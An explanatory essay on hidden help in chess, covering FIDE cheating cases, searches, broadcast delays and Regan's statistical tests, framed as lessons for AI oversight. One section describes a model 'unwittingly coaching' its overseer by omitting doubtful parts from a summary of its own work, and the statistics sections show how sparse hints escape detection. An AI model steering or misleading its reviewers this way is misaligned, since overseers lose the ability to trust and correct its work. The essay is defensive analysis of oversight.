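# Detecting hidden help: what chess, bridge, exams and peer review teach about keeping AI overseers from being secretly coached

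## What a covert assistance channel is

A covert assistance channel is a hidden route by which a person who is supposed to decide alone receives advice from someone or something else. The helper may be an accomplice in the audience, a chess engine (a program that calculates strong moves) on a phone, or a language model. Organisers of chess and bridge tournaments, examinations and court hearings have long worked to close such channels. People who check the work of AI systems now face a similar problem, because a model that can do the work can also supply the checker with a judgement of it.

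On 12 December 1996, in Las Palmas, world champion Garry Kasparov was playing Viswanathan Anand, the world's number two. On his 20th move he considered a pawn push, 20.g4, but could not make it work, so he moved a bishop instead. The players later agreed a draw. Meanwhile, in the press room, Kasparov's assistant Yury Dokhoian had checked 20.g4 with the chess program Fritz and found that it won. According to ChessBase's *A history of cheating in chess (4)*, Kasparov later said that if a friend had just come in and signalled "now!", he would have worked out 20.g4 and played it.

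He had already seen the move, so the signal would have told him only that a win was there to find. Nobody can replay the game to test his claim, but ChessBase also reports a small, legal demonstration. At a London dinner where amateurs played grandmasters with an adviser at each table, Kasparov by his own account said only "wow!" before a critical sacrifice, and two people at his table worked it out in under a minute.

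### How little has to come back

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and *n* bits can specify one of 2ⁿ options. One bit is enough to signal either "think now" or "carry on", and two bits can identify one of the four suits in bridge. Five bits can identify one of 32 chess moves, which is roughly the number of legal moves in a middlegame position. A player who has already narrowed the choice to two moves needs only one bit, so better players can use shorter messages.

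The timing of a signal also carries information. If a helper can cough once in a game of 40 moves, choosing when to cough singles out one of the 40 moves and so conveys about 5.3 bits (log₂ 40), even though anyone watching hears only one cough.

Goldowsky's *How to Catch a Chess Cheater* reports Anand's estimate that one yes-or-no answer per game, about whether a sacrifice is sound, could be worth 150 rating points. Under the standard chess rating formula, a player rated 150 points above an opponent should score 1/(1 + 10^(−150/400)), or about 0.70 points per game, compared with 0.50 for equally rated players. Kenneth Regan, the computer scientist Goldowsky profiles, builds statistical tests for chess cheating and thought the estimate reliable.

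That is expert opinion. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (Keren, 2026) provides a measurement. It set two engines to the strength of a modest club player and let a far stronger engine replace a few of White's moves. Each average below comes from a million games. With no help, White scored about 0.51.

| Moves supplied | At random moments | When the gain passes a set threshold | When the gain now beats the expected gain from waiting |
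|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.512 | 0.656 | 0.705 |
| 2 | 0.533 | 0.762 | 0.822 |
| 3 | 0.553 | 0.838 | not tested |
| 5 | 0.585 | not tested | not tested |

One well-timed move helped far more than five random ones. The figures probably overstate what a person would gain, since engines turn a good position into a win more reliably than people do. After comparing engine games with human games at the same rating, Keren subtracts 0.08, which leaves a score of about 0.63 for a single move. By the rating formula, that is a gain of about 85 points, well below Anand's 150, even though the help is a whole move rather than one bit. Anand may have had much stronger players in mind, who can do more with a hint.

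### Three steps

For a covert assistance channel to work, the problem must leave the room, a helper must solve it, and the advice must come back in time for the person to use it. At Las Palmas, the first two steps happened legitimately, since the press room had the position and the chess program Fritz found the answer, but there was no way to get that answer back to the board.

Much more information has to reach the helper than comes back. Keren's helper has to examine the position after every move by the opponent, but it gives advice only once or twice in a game. The positions therefore have to be sent out more or less continuously, while the advice takes a second or two to return. An organiser trying to intercept the advice has very little to look for. The outgoing information gives them more to look for, but at a broadcast event the organisers supply it themselves.

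"The room" can also be very small. A player who consults a telephone in the toilet carries the problem out and the advice back in his head. In *Revisited* (2022), Frederic Friedel, a co-founder of ChessBase, recalls that when he first proposed delaying chess broadcasts, in 2005, a helper needed a large desktop computer, typically far from the hall. By 2022 he thought a spectator's smartwatch might be enough, though he had not tried it.

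### Four families of control

Searching people, or isolating them from anyone who might signal, makes it harder for advice to reach them. Searching also removes a device in their pocket that could produce the advice itself. Delaying or withholding the problem makes it harder for an outside helper to see it in time. If a chess game's moves reach the internet fifteen minutes late, an accomplice at home is solving a position that the player has already moved past.

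One way to block covert assistance is to stop the helper from solving the problem. For example, a company that runs a language model could make it decline examination questions while the examination is in progress. This works only if a company controls the helper. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, is free software that anyone can run on their own machine, so no company can disable it during a game.

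Examining results afterwards blocks none of the three steps, but looks for signs of the advice in the person's decisions. Its great advantage is that a cheat can hide a device but has to play the moves in public. It comes too late to protect the game being examined, so it is useful for deterring people and correcting the record.

People have long disagreed about whether one control makes another unnecessary. A chess journalist objected that Friedel's broadcast delay only made sense alongside searches, blocked radio signals and closed doors, and that organisers who had all of those didn't need to spoil the broadcast as well. The objection holds if the other measures work perfectly. If a receiver gets past the search, the delay still matters, because an accomplice in the hall would have to walk out after every move to pass it on, and Friedel thought guards would easily notice that. The delay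 doesn't stop a spectator who watches the board directly and has a chess engine on his wrist.

### What a suspicious result proves

A z-score is the number of standard deviations by which a result differs from what one would expect of an honest person. The standard deviation measures the usual size of chance variation. If a candidate's earlier work predicts 60 correct answers out of 100, with a standard deviation of 5, a score of 70 has a z-score of 2. According to the slides *Cheating Detection and Player Estimation*, an honest person reaches a z-score of 2 or higher by chance about once in 44 tries, 3 or higher once in 740, 4 or higher once in 32,000, and 5 or higher once in 3.5 million.

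A false positive is an honest person whom the test flags, and the base rate is the share of all the people tested who are receiving hidden help. In a group of 900 candidates, 20 of whom have hidden help, the base rate is about 2%. If the examiners flag everyone with a z-score of 2 or more, one in 44 of the 880 honest candidates will be flagged by chance, which gives 20 false positives. If they also flag half of the 20 cheats, two thirds of the 30 people flagged are innocent.

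The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is with hidden help than without it. Here it is 1/2 divided by 1/44, or 22. Before the test, the odds that a given candidate had help were 20 to 880, or 1 to 44. Multiplying by 22 gives odds of 1 to 2, the same as the ratio of ten cheats to twenty honest candidates.

The base rate can matter as much as the score. *Cheating Detection and Player Estimation* estimates that 1 in 5,000 to 10,000 players cheats in in-person chess, and 1 in 50 to 200 in online chess. An honest player reaches a z-score of 3.54 about once in 5,000 tries. If every cheat also reached it, which is a generous assumption, flagging that score among 5,000 in-person players would pick out about one cheat and one honest player, so an accusation would be wrong about half the time. Among 5,000 online players, with a base rate of 1 in 100, it would pick out about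 50 cheats and one honest player. These base rates are informed guesses; a companion set of slides, *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection*, presents its figure of 1 in 5,000 for in-person chess as an opinion.

Large events produce alarming scores even when nobody cheats. Goldowsky notes that in an open tournament with a thousand honest players, at least one will very probably reach a z-score of 3. If each player has a one in 740 chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is about three in four.

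Small hints cause the opposite problem. If hidden advice lifts the candidate above from 60 correct answers to 61, the z-score is 0.2, too low to make an examiner suspicious. Regan told Goldowsky that an isolated move is "almost uncatchable" by his regular methods. His idea for such cases, untested at the time, was to look only at critical positions where several moves look equally good, and to choose those positions without regard to what the player did. With four equal choices, an honest player picks the engine's move one time in four, so each match has a likelihood ratio of at most 4. Five matches out of five give a ratio of at most 4⁵, or 1,024. Against a base rate of 1 in 5,000, that still leaves odds of about five to one that the player is honest.

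More refined tests help only partly. *Chess Signatures of Play* (Turk and Polson, 2026) presents a test that follows the order of events within a game and checks whether a player's accuracy rises just when positions become hard. In the paper's simulations, the test caught blatant help 98% of the time but almost never caught subtle help, which Keren's results suggest is often all a cheat needs.

### Overseers, and three kinds of help

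An overseer is a person whose job is to check, approve or judge what an AI system does or produces. Examples include an engineer who reviews a model's code before a company uses it and a grader who rates a model's answers.

An overseer's approval works as a check only if it is the overseer's own judgement. Suppose that 10 in every 100 pieces of a model's work contain a serious fault, and that an overseer working alone catches 8 of them and approves the other 2. An overseer who goes along with the model's advice on what to conclude may approve all 10. Approval is then equally likely for sound and faulty work (a likelihood ratio of 1), so the company learns nothing from it. This can happen even if the model isn't scheming, because a model that missed a fault while writing the code may well miss it again while advising on the review.

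Coaching is willing when the person seeks the hidden advice, as when a chess player gets moves by telephone, or a reviewer short of time pastes the work into a language model and submits its verdict as his own. Coaching is unwitting when the person does not know that a model is steering them, for instance because the model's summary of its own work omits the part that would have raised doubts. In that case nobody has to pass information secretly, because the model already has the problem and its advice arrives inside the material under review. A search would find nothing, and the overseer could truthfully deny having had any help.

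Assistance from a model is disclosed when the rules allow it and someone records it. After Las Palmas, Kasparov promoted a chess equivalent, "Advanced Chess", in which both players openly use a computer during the game. In the first such match, in León, Spain, Veselin Topalov held him to 3–3, though according to ChessBase Kasparov had just beaten him 5–1 without computers. The next year Anand beat Anatoly Karpov 5–1, helped by Karpov's inexperience at operating the computer. Readers knew that the scores measured how well each player worked with a computer.

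Disclosure also makes help acceptable in oversight. An overseer who can consult a model may well find more faults than one who can't. If the record shows the help, anyone relying on the approval can treat it as joint work and have someone without a model review a sample of the same cases. If the help is secret, they will mistake the approval for an independent second opinion.

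## Searches and broadcast delays at chess tournaments

FIDE, the International Chess Federation, sets the rules for most serious in-person chess, and its ethics panels punish players who use hidden help. Four cases since 2010 are documented well enough to show how each player got his advice and how he was caught. All four players held the grandmaster title, the highest in chess, and FIDE found them all guilty.

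### Four grandmasters

Sébastien Feller played nine games for France at the 2010 Chess Olympiad in Khanty-Mansiysk, Russia, and won a €5,000 prize for the best result on the fifth board. His helper, Cyril Marzolo, was in France. According to the judgment printed in ChessBase's *FIDE confirms sanctions in French cheating case* (2012), Marzolo followed the games live on the internet, analysed them with chess engines and texted moves to the French captain, Arnaud Hauchard, who passed them to Feller in the hall. The Week in Chess' *On cheating at chess using computers* (2011) says Hauchard was suspected of indicating squares by standing behind particular boards.

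Nobody at the Olympiad caught them. On 27 September, Marzolo was visiting Joanna Pomian, a vice-president of the French federation, and left his phone on the table when he went out of the room. While France was playing Austria, she saw a message arrive, apparently from Hauchard, telling him to send moves. Pomian told the federation's president, who watched a later match and saw Hauchard repeatedly go out to check his phone. An itemised phone bill then showed that Marzolo had sent dozens of texts during Feller's games.

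The channel worked unevenly. Marzolo testified that he supplied nearly every move from the 12th on against one opponent, about ten moves against another and at most five against a third. Feller still lost two games. Hauchard told teammates that the system had not worked well at first, and that later Feller sometimes ran short of time after about move 30. Marzolo said Feller wanted to stop after losing to an Austrian, because Hauchard had made mistakes relaying the moves. FIDE banned Hauchard for three years, Feller for two years and nine months, and Marzolo for eighteen months, half of it suspended. Feller and Hauchard contested the charges.

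Georgian champion Gaioz Nigalidze cheated without an accomplice at the Dubai Open in April 2015. His opponent, the Armenian grandmaster Tigran Petrosian (a namesake of the former world champion), noticed that Nigalidze answered his moves promptly and then hurried to the toilet, always to the same cubicle. Petrosian twice replied so fast that Nigalidze had no time to leave, and by Petrosian's account Nigalidze made mistakes both times.

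Petrosian complained. In *Dubai* (Shah, 2015), the chief arbiter says that he followed Nigalidze, waited outside the toilet for almost six minutes and then checked his pockets, but found nothing. After Nigalidze's next visit, the arbiter searched the cubicle and found a smartphone under toilet paper. Nigalidze denied owning it, but it was logged in to a social network under his account, and a chess program on it was analysing his game. FIDE found him guilty of using an engine during the game, banned him for three years and took away his title.

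Igors Rausis's results attracted attention. Between May 2013 and July 2019 his rating rose from 2518 to 2686, which made him world number 53 at the age of 58. Doggers reports in *GM Igors Rausis Under Cheating Investigation* that he did this mostly by beating much weaker players. This is legal, and because FIDE's formula treats any rating gap above 400 points as 400, a win over even a very weak opponent earned him 0.8 points. But it requires winning almost every game, and in the July 2019 rating calculations he had scored 24.5 out of 25.

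Statistical work by Kenneth Regan, who advises FIDE, led its officials to follow Rausis "for months". At a tournament in Strasbourg that July, a phone turned up in a toilet he had just used, and he signed a statement that it was his. FIDE later banned him for six years, twice as long as Nigalidze, because he had confessed to several violations. It also revoked his title.

Kirill Shevchenko, a 22-year-old in the world's top 100, played two rounds of the Spanish Team Championship in October 2024. Both opponents, Bassem Amin and Francisco Vallejo Pons, complained that he kept leaving for the toilet. Someone found a phone in a toilet, with a handwritten note asking people not to touch it. Nobody could tell whose it was, so the chief arbiter had the bathroom locked and waited to see who would come back. According to FIDE, Shevchenko tried the locked door but did not use another bathroom that was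 open. *Shevchenko Expelled From Spanish Team Championship After Phone Found In Toilet* (McGourty, 2024) reported that the arbiters also thought the handwriting pointed to him. The organisers expelled him and changed his draw and his win to losses.

Within a week Shevchenko confessed to using the phone during the game against Vallejo. His lawyers argued that this was a clumsy attempt rather than completed cheating. The appeal chamber answered that FIDE's code punishes attempts and completed cheating equally, and that he had admitted the act anyway. It gave no weight to reports of a second phone, because nobody had produced evidence that it existed. Chessdom's *Three-year worldwide ban for Kirill Shevchenko, Grandmaster title is revoked* (2025) reproduces the appeal decision in full.

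The statistics did not help either side much. On the Vallejo game, three of Regan's eight tests passed the level that FIDE accepts as supporting evidence, but FIDE's prosecutors agreed that they could not use those three and ignore the other five. In August 2025 the chamber confirmed a three-year ban, with one year suspended, and revoked the accused player's grandmaster title, which the first panel had let him keep. The active part of the ban ended on 18 October 2026, but the suspended year can still take effect if he offends again before 18 October 2027.

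### What gave them away

Two of the four cases, Nigalidze's and Shevchenko's, began when opponents noticed odd behaviour. The case against Rausis began with statistics, and the case against Feller began with a text message on a phone lying on a table in France. None began with a scan by a metal detector or similar device. The accounts describe only one search of a player's pockets, in Dubai, and it found nothing.

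FIDE's first decision on Shevchenko starts with the discovery of the phone, but the appeal chamber wrote that arbiters were already watching him because his opponents had complained. A scan played no part in either account.

Four cases cannot show that scans are useless, because a player who expects a search at the door may decide not to cheat, and then there is no case to count. Or he may instead hide the phone elsewhere in the building, where a body scan will miss it. Three of these four players used phones that were found in toilets.

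Watching people has the opposite weakness. It can direct officials to the right cubicle, but frequent trips to the toilet can have many innocent explanations, and in Dubai the arbiter had little to act on until he found the phone. MS Gopakumar, who headed the anti-cheating team at the 2025 World Cup in Goa, India, told Nair (2025), in *FIDE World Cup 2025*, that he first noticed the cheats he had caught at Indian tournaments because of their posture at the board, and then investigated further.

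FIDE therefore needs players to report what they see without accusing each other in public. Under its *Fair Play Regulations* (2024), a player may privately ask an arbiter to watch someone. A formal complaint must be in writing, and FIDE treats it as "manifestly unfounded" if its only basis is that a person is playing better than their rating. Players who make accusations without reasonable grounds risk punishment. In July 2026, FIDE sanctioned the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik for false or unjustified public accusations, among other breaches.

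### Three levels of protection

FIDE's *Fair Play Protection Measures* (2024) sorts tournaments into three levels by importance and prize money. The current version took effect on 18 November 2024, a month after Shevchenko's expulsion.

| Level | Main events | Staff | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | World and major continental events; all-play-all tournaments with an average rating of at least 2650 (women: 2450); prize funds above €100,000 | A team with no other official role at the event | Random and post-game checks; regular checks of the venue; separate toilets; secure storage for devices; statistical screening of all games |
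| Increased | National championships; events where players can qualify for international titles; all-play-all tournaments averaging at least 2500 (women: 2300); prize funds from €15,000 | At least one specialist | Recommended: separate or monitored toilets; suitable detectors; random and post-game checks where reasonable |
| Standard | National youth championships and all other FIDE-rated events | One person in charge, who may also be an arbiter | At least one item from the equipment list; encouragement to make random checks |

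At the maximum level, FIDE wants a team of five specialists and five local volunteers for 500 players at one type of event, and three specialists and two volunteers at the other.

The equipment annex lists hand-held and walk-through metal detectors, closed-circuit cameras, magnets, thermal cameras, Bluetooth scanners, signal detectors and non-linear scanners. A signal detector can find a device only while the device is transmitting. A non-linear scanner detects the semiconductors inside electronics, so it also finds a phone that is switched off. In FIDE's *Anti-Cheating Protection Measures* (2018), the hand-held metal detector was still the first choice, and FIDE considered it enough in most cases.

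Venue checks matter more than the annex for finding a phone in a waste bin. The Dubai Open, with $50,000 in prizes, and the Spanish Team Championship would both fall under the middle level today, where FIDE recommends but does not require monitoring the toilets. For now, FIDE applies the measures, including those at the maximum level, only to its own world events and events that receive its funding, and encourages everyone else to adopt them.

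FIDE did not include broadcast delays in this document. Organisers set them for individual events, or regional bodies do. The European Chess Union's *European Anti-cheating rules*, for example, set a 15-minute delay for the main European championships.

### What players go through now

At the World Cup in Goa, officials began searching the hall nearly two hours before play. Gopakumar led nine officers, who scanned the players on the way in, monitored them during the games and checked some at random afterwards. They also counted how often each player went to the toilet or fetched water. Regan's software compared the quality of each player's moves with their rating, and the officers watched a player more closely if the gap was large. The official broadcasts ran on a 15-minute delay.

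Amateurs get much the same treatment. For the World Amateur Championships in Serbia in November 2025, FIDE (2025) told players to expect a scan before every round and possibly more during and after it. Officers would also use "long-range devices" during play without interrupting anyone. Watches, pens and earplugs needed approval. A scan usually takes no more than 30 seconds, but a post-game check could go further and include taking off shoes. Players could not visit the toilet between the end of the game and the check, so they could not get rid of a device they were carrying. This rule would not expose a phone left in the toilet earlier; the people searching the building would have to find it. The broadcast delay was again 15 minutes.

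The Candidates Tournament decides who challenges the world chess champion. At the April 2026 tournament in Cyprus, the eight players went through electronic scans before and after each round.

### When a broadcast delay works

Suppose that a player's opponent makes a move at noon and the organisers publish it *D* minutes later. The helper needs another *h* minutes to see the position, find a good reply and get it back into the hall. The advice therefore arrives at *D + h* minutes past noon. If it remains useful until *T* minutes past noon, the delay works only when

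*D + h > T*.

For advice about a single move, *T* is the time the player can spare for that move. With a delay of 15 minutes and a helper who needs one minute, the player has to wait 16 minutes. The table shows the effect of this wait on the player's clock under four time controls. The first was used in Dubai in 2015, and the last two are common for rapid and blitz chess. All four give the player a starting amount of time plus a few extra seconds for every move.

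| Time control | Time for 40 moves | Average per move | Average for the other moves after one wait | After three waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 min + 30 s | 110 min | 2 min 45 s | 2 min 25 s | 1 min 41 s |
| 45 min + 30 s | 65 min | 1 min 38 s | 1 min 15 s | 28 s |
| 15 min + 10 s | 21 min 40 s | 33 s | 9 s | not possible |
| 3 min + 2 s | 4 min 20 s | 7 s | not possible | not possible |

In blitz, the delay completely protects against a helper who relies on the broadcast. A 40-move game takes less than nine minutes, so it is usually over before its first move reaches the internet. In rapid chess, waiting once for the broadcast to catch up would use almost all of a player's time.

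In classical chess, the slow form in the first row, the delay still stops a player who wants advice on every move. But a player who wants it only once can wait 16 minutes in a critical position and still have nearly two and a half minutes for each of his other moves. Long thinks are normal at this speed, so the pause alone would not look odd. Keren's engine experiment showed that one good move can be worth a lot.

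The delay does make it harder to choose the one move on which to get help. A helper who sees the game live can wait for an opportunity before sending advice. A helper who sees it 15 minutes late cannot, so the player has to recognise the critical moment himself and then use up much of his time waiting, without knowing whether there is anything to find. Keren's best results depended on a helper that picked the moment by calculating the gain.

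*T* can also grow, or the wait can shrink. Advice to turn down a draw, or to attack on one side of the board, may stay useful for half an hour. If the opponent spends 15 minutes on a move, then by the time he plays it the helper will have seen the position he was thinking about, and may already have an answer to his most likely move.

The same broadcast delay is more effective in faster games. For 2026, FIDE has allowed tournaments with 45 minutes plus 30 seconds a move to count towards standard ratings, which previously required slower games. At that speed, waiting out the delay once uses a quarter of a player's time for 40 moves, compared with about a seventh at the Dubai time control.

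A delay could have greatly disrupted the help Feller received, because Marzolo depended on the live broadcast and Feller got into time trouble even without a delay. Waiting 16 minutes for each of the ten or so moves he received in one game would have taken about 160 minutes, more than the whole allowance in the first row of the table. In a simpler case at the 2008 Dubai Open, the organisers banned an Iranian player who was getting text messages from someone watching the live broadcast, according to Chess Daily News.

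Hauchard, however, was in the hall and could see the boards. He could have sent out the positions himself, though he would have needed more trips to his phone. For anyone who can see the boards, *D* is zero, however long the organisers delay the internet feed. The organisers in Goa had separate rules for spectators. Visitors could bring phones only to the first viewing session of the day, and had to keep them in silent and airplane mode. In later sessions they had to hand in all electronics, and anyone who left could not come back until the next session.

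A delay does nothing about a phone in the toilet, so it would not have hindered Nigalidze, Rausis or Shevchenko.

### Objections to the searches

Hikaru Nakamura, then the world number two, complained about the Candidates scans on his livestream: "Are we Mossad agents in Iran or something? We're chess players." World Chess' opinion piece *Chess Decided To Become An Airport* agrees with him, arguing that with eight players, cameras on every angle and arbiters watching every hand, the chance of successful electronic cheating is roughly zero, so the scanners are there for show. But the scanners were also in use at that event, and a low risk with them in place doesn't show what the risk would be without them. Hans Niemann replied to Nakamura that he had spent years accusing other players. Many people suspected Niemann of cheating after he beat Magnus Carlsen in 2022, and he denies ever having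 cheated in person.

In *Malcolm Pein on Unfair Play*, the chess organiser and journalist Malcolm Pein (2025) objects more to the people in charge of the equipment than to the equipment itself. He wants FIDE to dissolve its Fair Play Commission, which handles anti-cheating work, because it has more power than the arbiters. He would let arbiters run tournaments again and have a separate body concentrate on technological threats. At the 2022 Olympiad, the commission's chairman told him off for chatting with an old friend over coffee in a corridor outside the playing hall. He also reports that a group of senior arbiters complained to FIDE by letter, as did 13 tournament organisers, who said the extra cost and trouble discouraged them from holding events.

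Pein accepts the need for professional controls and says there is general agreement about delaying broadcasts. But captains already have to keep silent in the playing hall, and he finds it absurd to suspect them of cheating because they talk in a corridor outside. The case of Feller's captain is the reason to watch captains at all, but a conversation in a patrolled corridor seems to add little to the risk.

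The sharpest complaints came from the 2025 World Senior Team Championships in Prague. Nigel Povah, who manages England's senior teams, wrote to FIDE that two players had agreed a draw after 15 moves and then been searched for about half an hour, as one of them had told him directly. He had also heard second-hand that officials had in effect strip-searched a woman who had won her first four games. An arbiter at the event described long queues and wallet checks that the players found humiliating, and said that FIDE had banned hearing aids. According to Pein's magazine, that ban was at the 2024 championship.

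Povah knew of no senior who had ever been caught cheating. That is weak evidence that none do, but the estimated rate of cheating supports him. By the rough estimate mentioned earlier, one player in 5,000 cheats in person. At that rate, an event the size of Prague, with about 500 players, has roughly a one in ten chance of including even one cheater. Almost everyone searched there is innocent, and half an hour is a long time for each of them to lose. His point about the short draw is less convincing. If officials exempted quick draws, a player with a device could avoid the search by agreeing to one.

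Searches can also lead to the expulsion of players who haven't cheated. At the 2022 World Under-20 Championship, Priyanka Nutakki had just won her sixth game when a routine search found a bag of earbuds in her jacket. According to ChessTech's *Trust was yesterday*, the organisers gave the point to her opponent and expelled her, although nothing suggested that she had cheated. Under FIDE's rules, bringing a forbidden device into the hall is itself an offence, so officials don't have to prove what a player did with it. But a player who forgot about a device can be expelled just as a cheat would be.

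FIDE had started to relax some requirements before these complaints. Its *Quarterly Report* (2024) describes a revision "with a view to easing fair play requirements", which added a mention of proportionality and reduced the requirements for one class of event. After the criticism grew, FIDE replaced the chair and secretary of its Fair Play Commission. Its *Fair Play Commission leadership update* promised discussions with players' federations and organisers and a "cost-efficient" policy, but also said that the training and checks at major events would continue "with even greater intensity". Players in Goa, Serbia and Cyprus were still searched.

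Povah suggested much harsher penalties as an alternative to searching everyone. FIDE's prosecutors made a similar case for deterrence when they asked the appeal chamber to take Shevchenko's title. Penalties don't harm honest players as long as the verdicts are right, but they deter only people who expect to be caught. Shevchenko knew, or could easily have known, that Nigalidze and Rausis had lost their titles, and he still used the phone.

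## Statistical tests for computer help in chess

When a search finds nothing, officials can still compare a player's moves with an engine's choices. But strong players find many of the same moves without help, so the comparison needs an estimate of how many this player would have found alone. FIDE has approved only Kenneth Regan's method of making that estimate.

### The screening test

Regan's method begins with a screening test, which ranks players for closer attention but doesn't decide guilt. The software runs a chess engine over the player's positions, normally from move 9 to move 60 of each game, and counts how often the player chose the move the engine rated best. When the player chose another move, the software measures how much worse that move was, in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn).

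The expected number of engine matches depends on the player's rating. In *Prof. Regan's statistical system explained*, Regan gives about 50 in 100 moves for a strong club player rated 2100. The figure is 39 at a rating of 1400 and 61 at 2800, which only the world's best players reach. The range is narrow partly because some positions have an obvious best move that everybody finds. If those make up a fifth of all positions, the 1400 player would match the engine on about a quarter of the others, and the 2800 player on about half.

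The software then converts each player's result to a scale with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 5, the same as for the number of heads in 100 flips of a fair coin. An honest player's score should vary around 50 just as the number of heads does, whatever the player's rating.

| Screening score | Standard deviations above 50 | How often chance alone produces it | Regan's alert level |
|---|---|---|---|
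| 60 | 2 | 1 in 44 | Top of the normal range |
| 65 | 3 | 1 in 741 | Amber |
| 70 | 4 | 1 in 31,574 | Orange |
| 75 | 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | Red |

With a fast enough server, officials can have the scores within an hour of the end of play. At an event as large as the Olympiad, Regan expects one or two honest players to score 65. If a player scores 65 at a smaller event, he suggests that arbiters watch that player, and the spectators, more closely. Even 70 is not proof, because FIDE events with prizes produce nearly 100,000 individual results a year, and about three honest players a year should reach 70 by luck. In 2023 Regan found a score of 75 from a player rated in the 1400s who had won only four points out of nine, fewer than he would expect from someone using an engine.

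Screening also protects players from their accusers. Someone who suspects an opponent may replay the game at home with an engine running and count a match whenever the opponent's move appears at the top of the engine's list. But an engine's first choice often changes as it calculates, so this method finds too many matches. The accuser may also pick out the most suspicious run of moves and ignore the rest. Regan's software analyzes the whole game and uses the same settings for every player. He suggests that officials may dismiss a complaint that rests only on home analysis if the screening score is below 60.

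### The full test

Screening uses averages over all kinds of positions, so a player who happened to face many easy decisions gets a high score. The full test corrects for this by estimating, for each position, the probability that a player of this rating would choose each legal move. Regan fitted the model to in-person games from 2010 to 2019, mostly between players of almost equal rating.

Let *rᵢ* be the probability that an honest player chooses the engine's favourite move in position *i*. The expected number of matches is the sum of these probabilities. Each position adds *rᵢ*(1 − *rᵢ*) to the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. The z-score is therefore

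*z = (matches observed − Σ rᵢ) / √(Σ rᵢ(1 − rᵢ))*.

Suppose a player rated 2100 matches the engine on 65 moves out of 100. Going by matches alone, the screening score is 65, three standard deviations above average. The full test then estimates the probability of a match as 0.8 in each of 40 fairly easy positions and 0.45 in each of the other 60. The expected number of matches is 32 + 27 = 59, and the standard deviation is √(40 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 60 × 0.45 × 0.55), or about 4.6. The z-score is 6/4.6, or about 1.3, which is ordinary. According to Regan, full tests most often show that the player's positions were easier than usual.

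The version that FIDE uses has three measures. One counts matches with the engine's top move, another gives credit for moves the engine rates as equal to it, and the third measures the average size of the player's errors. Regan combines the three into a single z-score, which he lowers by 10 to 15% because decisions within a game are not fully independent. He ran millions of randomised trials to check that the scores follow the expected bell curve at every rating. In *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection*, he explains that he accepted a less sensitive model so that people could understand its results.

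The full test takes hours of computing for each game. Regan has resisted technology that would make the test's results available on demand at tournaments, because he doesn't want officials to rush to judgement.

The method also depends on an accurate rating. Regan's figures imply that the expected number of matches rises by about 1.6 per 100 moves for every 100 rating points. A junior who is 300 points stronger than her rating should therefore make about 12 more matches than expected in 250 moves, which raises her z-score by about 1.5 even without cheating. During the pandemic, official ratings did not change while many young players kept improving, and Regan says that estimating their true strength became his main scientific task.

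### FIDE's thresholds

Under FIDE's rules, a z-score above 5.00 in in-person games creates a presumption of cheating, even without other evidence. Online the threshold is 4.25, which an honest player exceeds about once in 94,000 tries. Normally the accuser has to make the case, but if FIDE's Fair Play Commission brings proceedings based on such a score, the player has to show their innocence.

That is a heavy burden, because it is hard to prove that nobody sent you a move. An honest player could argue that his rating was out of date, or challenge the choice of games. But he has little defence if his result was just luck, so the threshold has to be high enough to make such luck very rare. With 100,000 results a year, chance alone should produce a z-score of 5 about once in 35 years.

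FIDE set the thresholds to meet a standard of proof called "comfortable satisfaction", which the Court of Arbitration for Sport uses in disciplinary cases. FIDE interprets this as 99% to 99.9% confidence, or odds between roughly 100 to 1 and 1,000 to 1. Regan prefers 99.5%, which means one wrong decision in 200.

A z-score of 2.50 or more can support the case against a player whom other evidence has already singled out, such as a phone found in his pocket. By itself, the score means little. An honest player reaches it about once in 161 tries, so a tournament with 500 honest players will have about three such scores.

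Regan gives a less clear-cut example, of an unnamed player who wore a heavy sweater in hot June weather and had a z-score of 3.29. Chance produces a score that high about once in 2,000 tries. If ten players a year dress like that, one of them will reach the score by luck only once in 200 years. (A sharper version of the model, and more games, later raised this player's score above 6.)

The argument is easy to misuse. An official who starts with a high score and then looks for something odd about the player will usually find it, even if it has nothing to do with cheating, such as the green sneakers in Regan's example. Even with a fixed list of ten oddities, each as rare as the sweater, officials will make a mistake about once in 20 years instead of once in 200.

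Online platforms can also record a player's clicks, move times and switches to another window as evidence. If this behaviour gives a second z-score that is independent of the one from the moves, and the two should be weighted equally, the combined score is their sum divided by √2. Two scores of 3.5 then combine to 4.95, although neither would reach FIDE's online threshold alone.

### Why the same score means different things

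The same score makes guilt far more likely online than in person, because cheating is much more common online. Regan puts the rate at about 1 in 50 online and roughly 1 in 10,000 in person. If every cheater reached a z-score of 4, the odds that a player with that score is guilty would be about 600 to one online, but only three to one in person.

In practice many cheats will not reach the threshold, because they take too little help. The table shows how much this matters.

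| z-score | In person (1 in 10,000), all cheats reach it | In person, a tenth of cheats reach it | Online (1 in 50), all cheats reach it | Online, a tenth of cheats reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.00 | 3 to 1 guilty | 3 to 1 innocent | 640 to 1 guilty | 64 to 1 guilty |
| 4.25 | 9 to 1 guilty | about even | 1,900 to 1 guilty | 190 to 1 guilty |
| 5.00 | 350 to 1 guilty | 35 to 1 guilty | 71,000 to 1 guilty | 7,100 to 1 guilty |

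*Statistical Chess Cheating Detection* argues that the odds do not depend on how many cheats the test catches, because a test that catches only a tenth of cheats would generally also be ten times less likely to flag a brilliant honest player. That would be true of a test that gave everybody lower scores. But if honest players' scores follow the bell curve, as Regan's trials were designed to ensure, one in 3.5 million honest players reaches 5.00, however few cheats do. At the in-person threshold, the odds in the second column are 35 to 1, or about 97%, which is below the range FIDE aims for.

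This doesn't make 5.00 a reckless threshold. Few players would ever face a case on statistics alone, and at a base rate of 1 in 5,000 the odds that a flagged player cheated double. But how confident anyone can be in a verdict depends on the share of players who cheat and the share of cheats who take enough help to reach the threshold, and nobody has measured either well.

### What a few hints do to the score

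The one or two well-timed hints that made such a difference in Keren's engine experiment would barely change a z-score. Suppose a player gets one hint in each of nine games, the test covers 250 of his moves, and without help he has an even chance of matching the engine on each move. Each hint then adds half a match on average, so nine hints add 4.5. The standard deviation of his number of matches is √(250 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7.9, so his z-score rises by 4.5/7.9, or about 0.6.

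This is far too little to notice. With that much help, the player has about a 1 in 37 chance of reaching even 2.50, compared with 1 in 161 for an honest player. The underrated junior gains more than twice as much because she is better than her rating.

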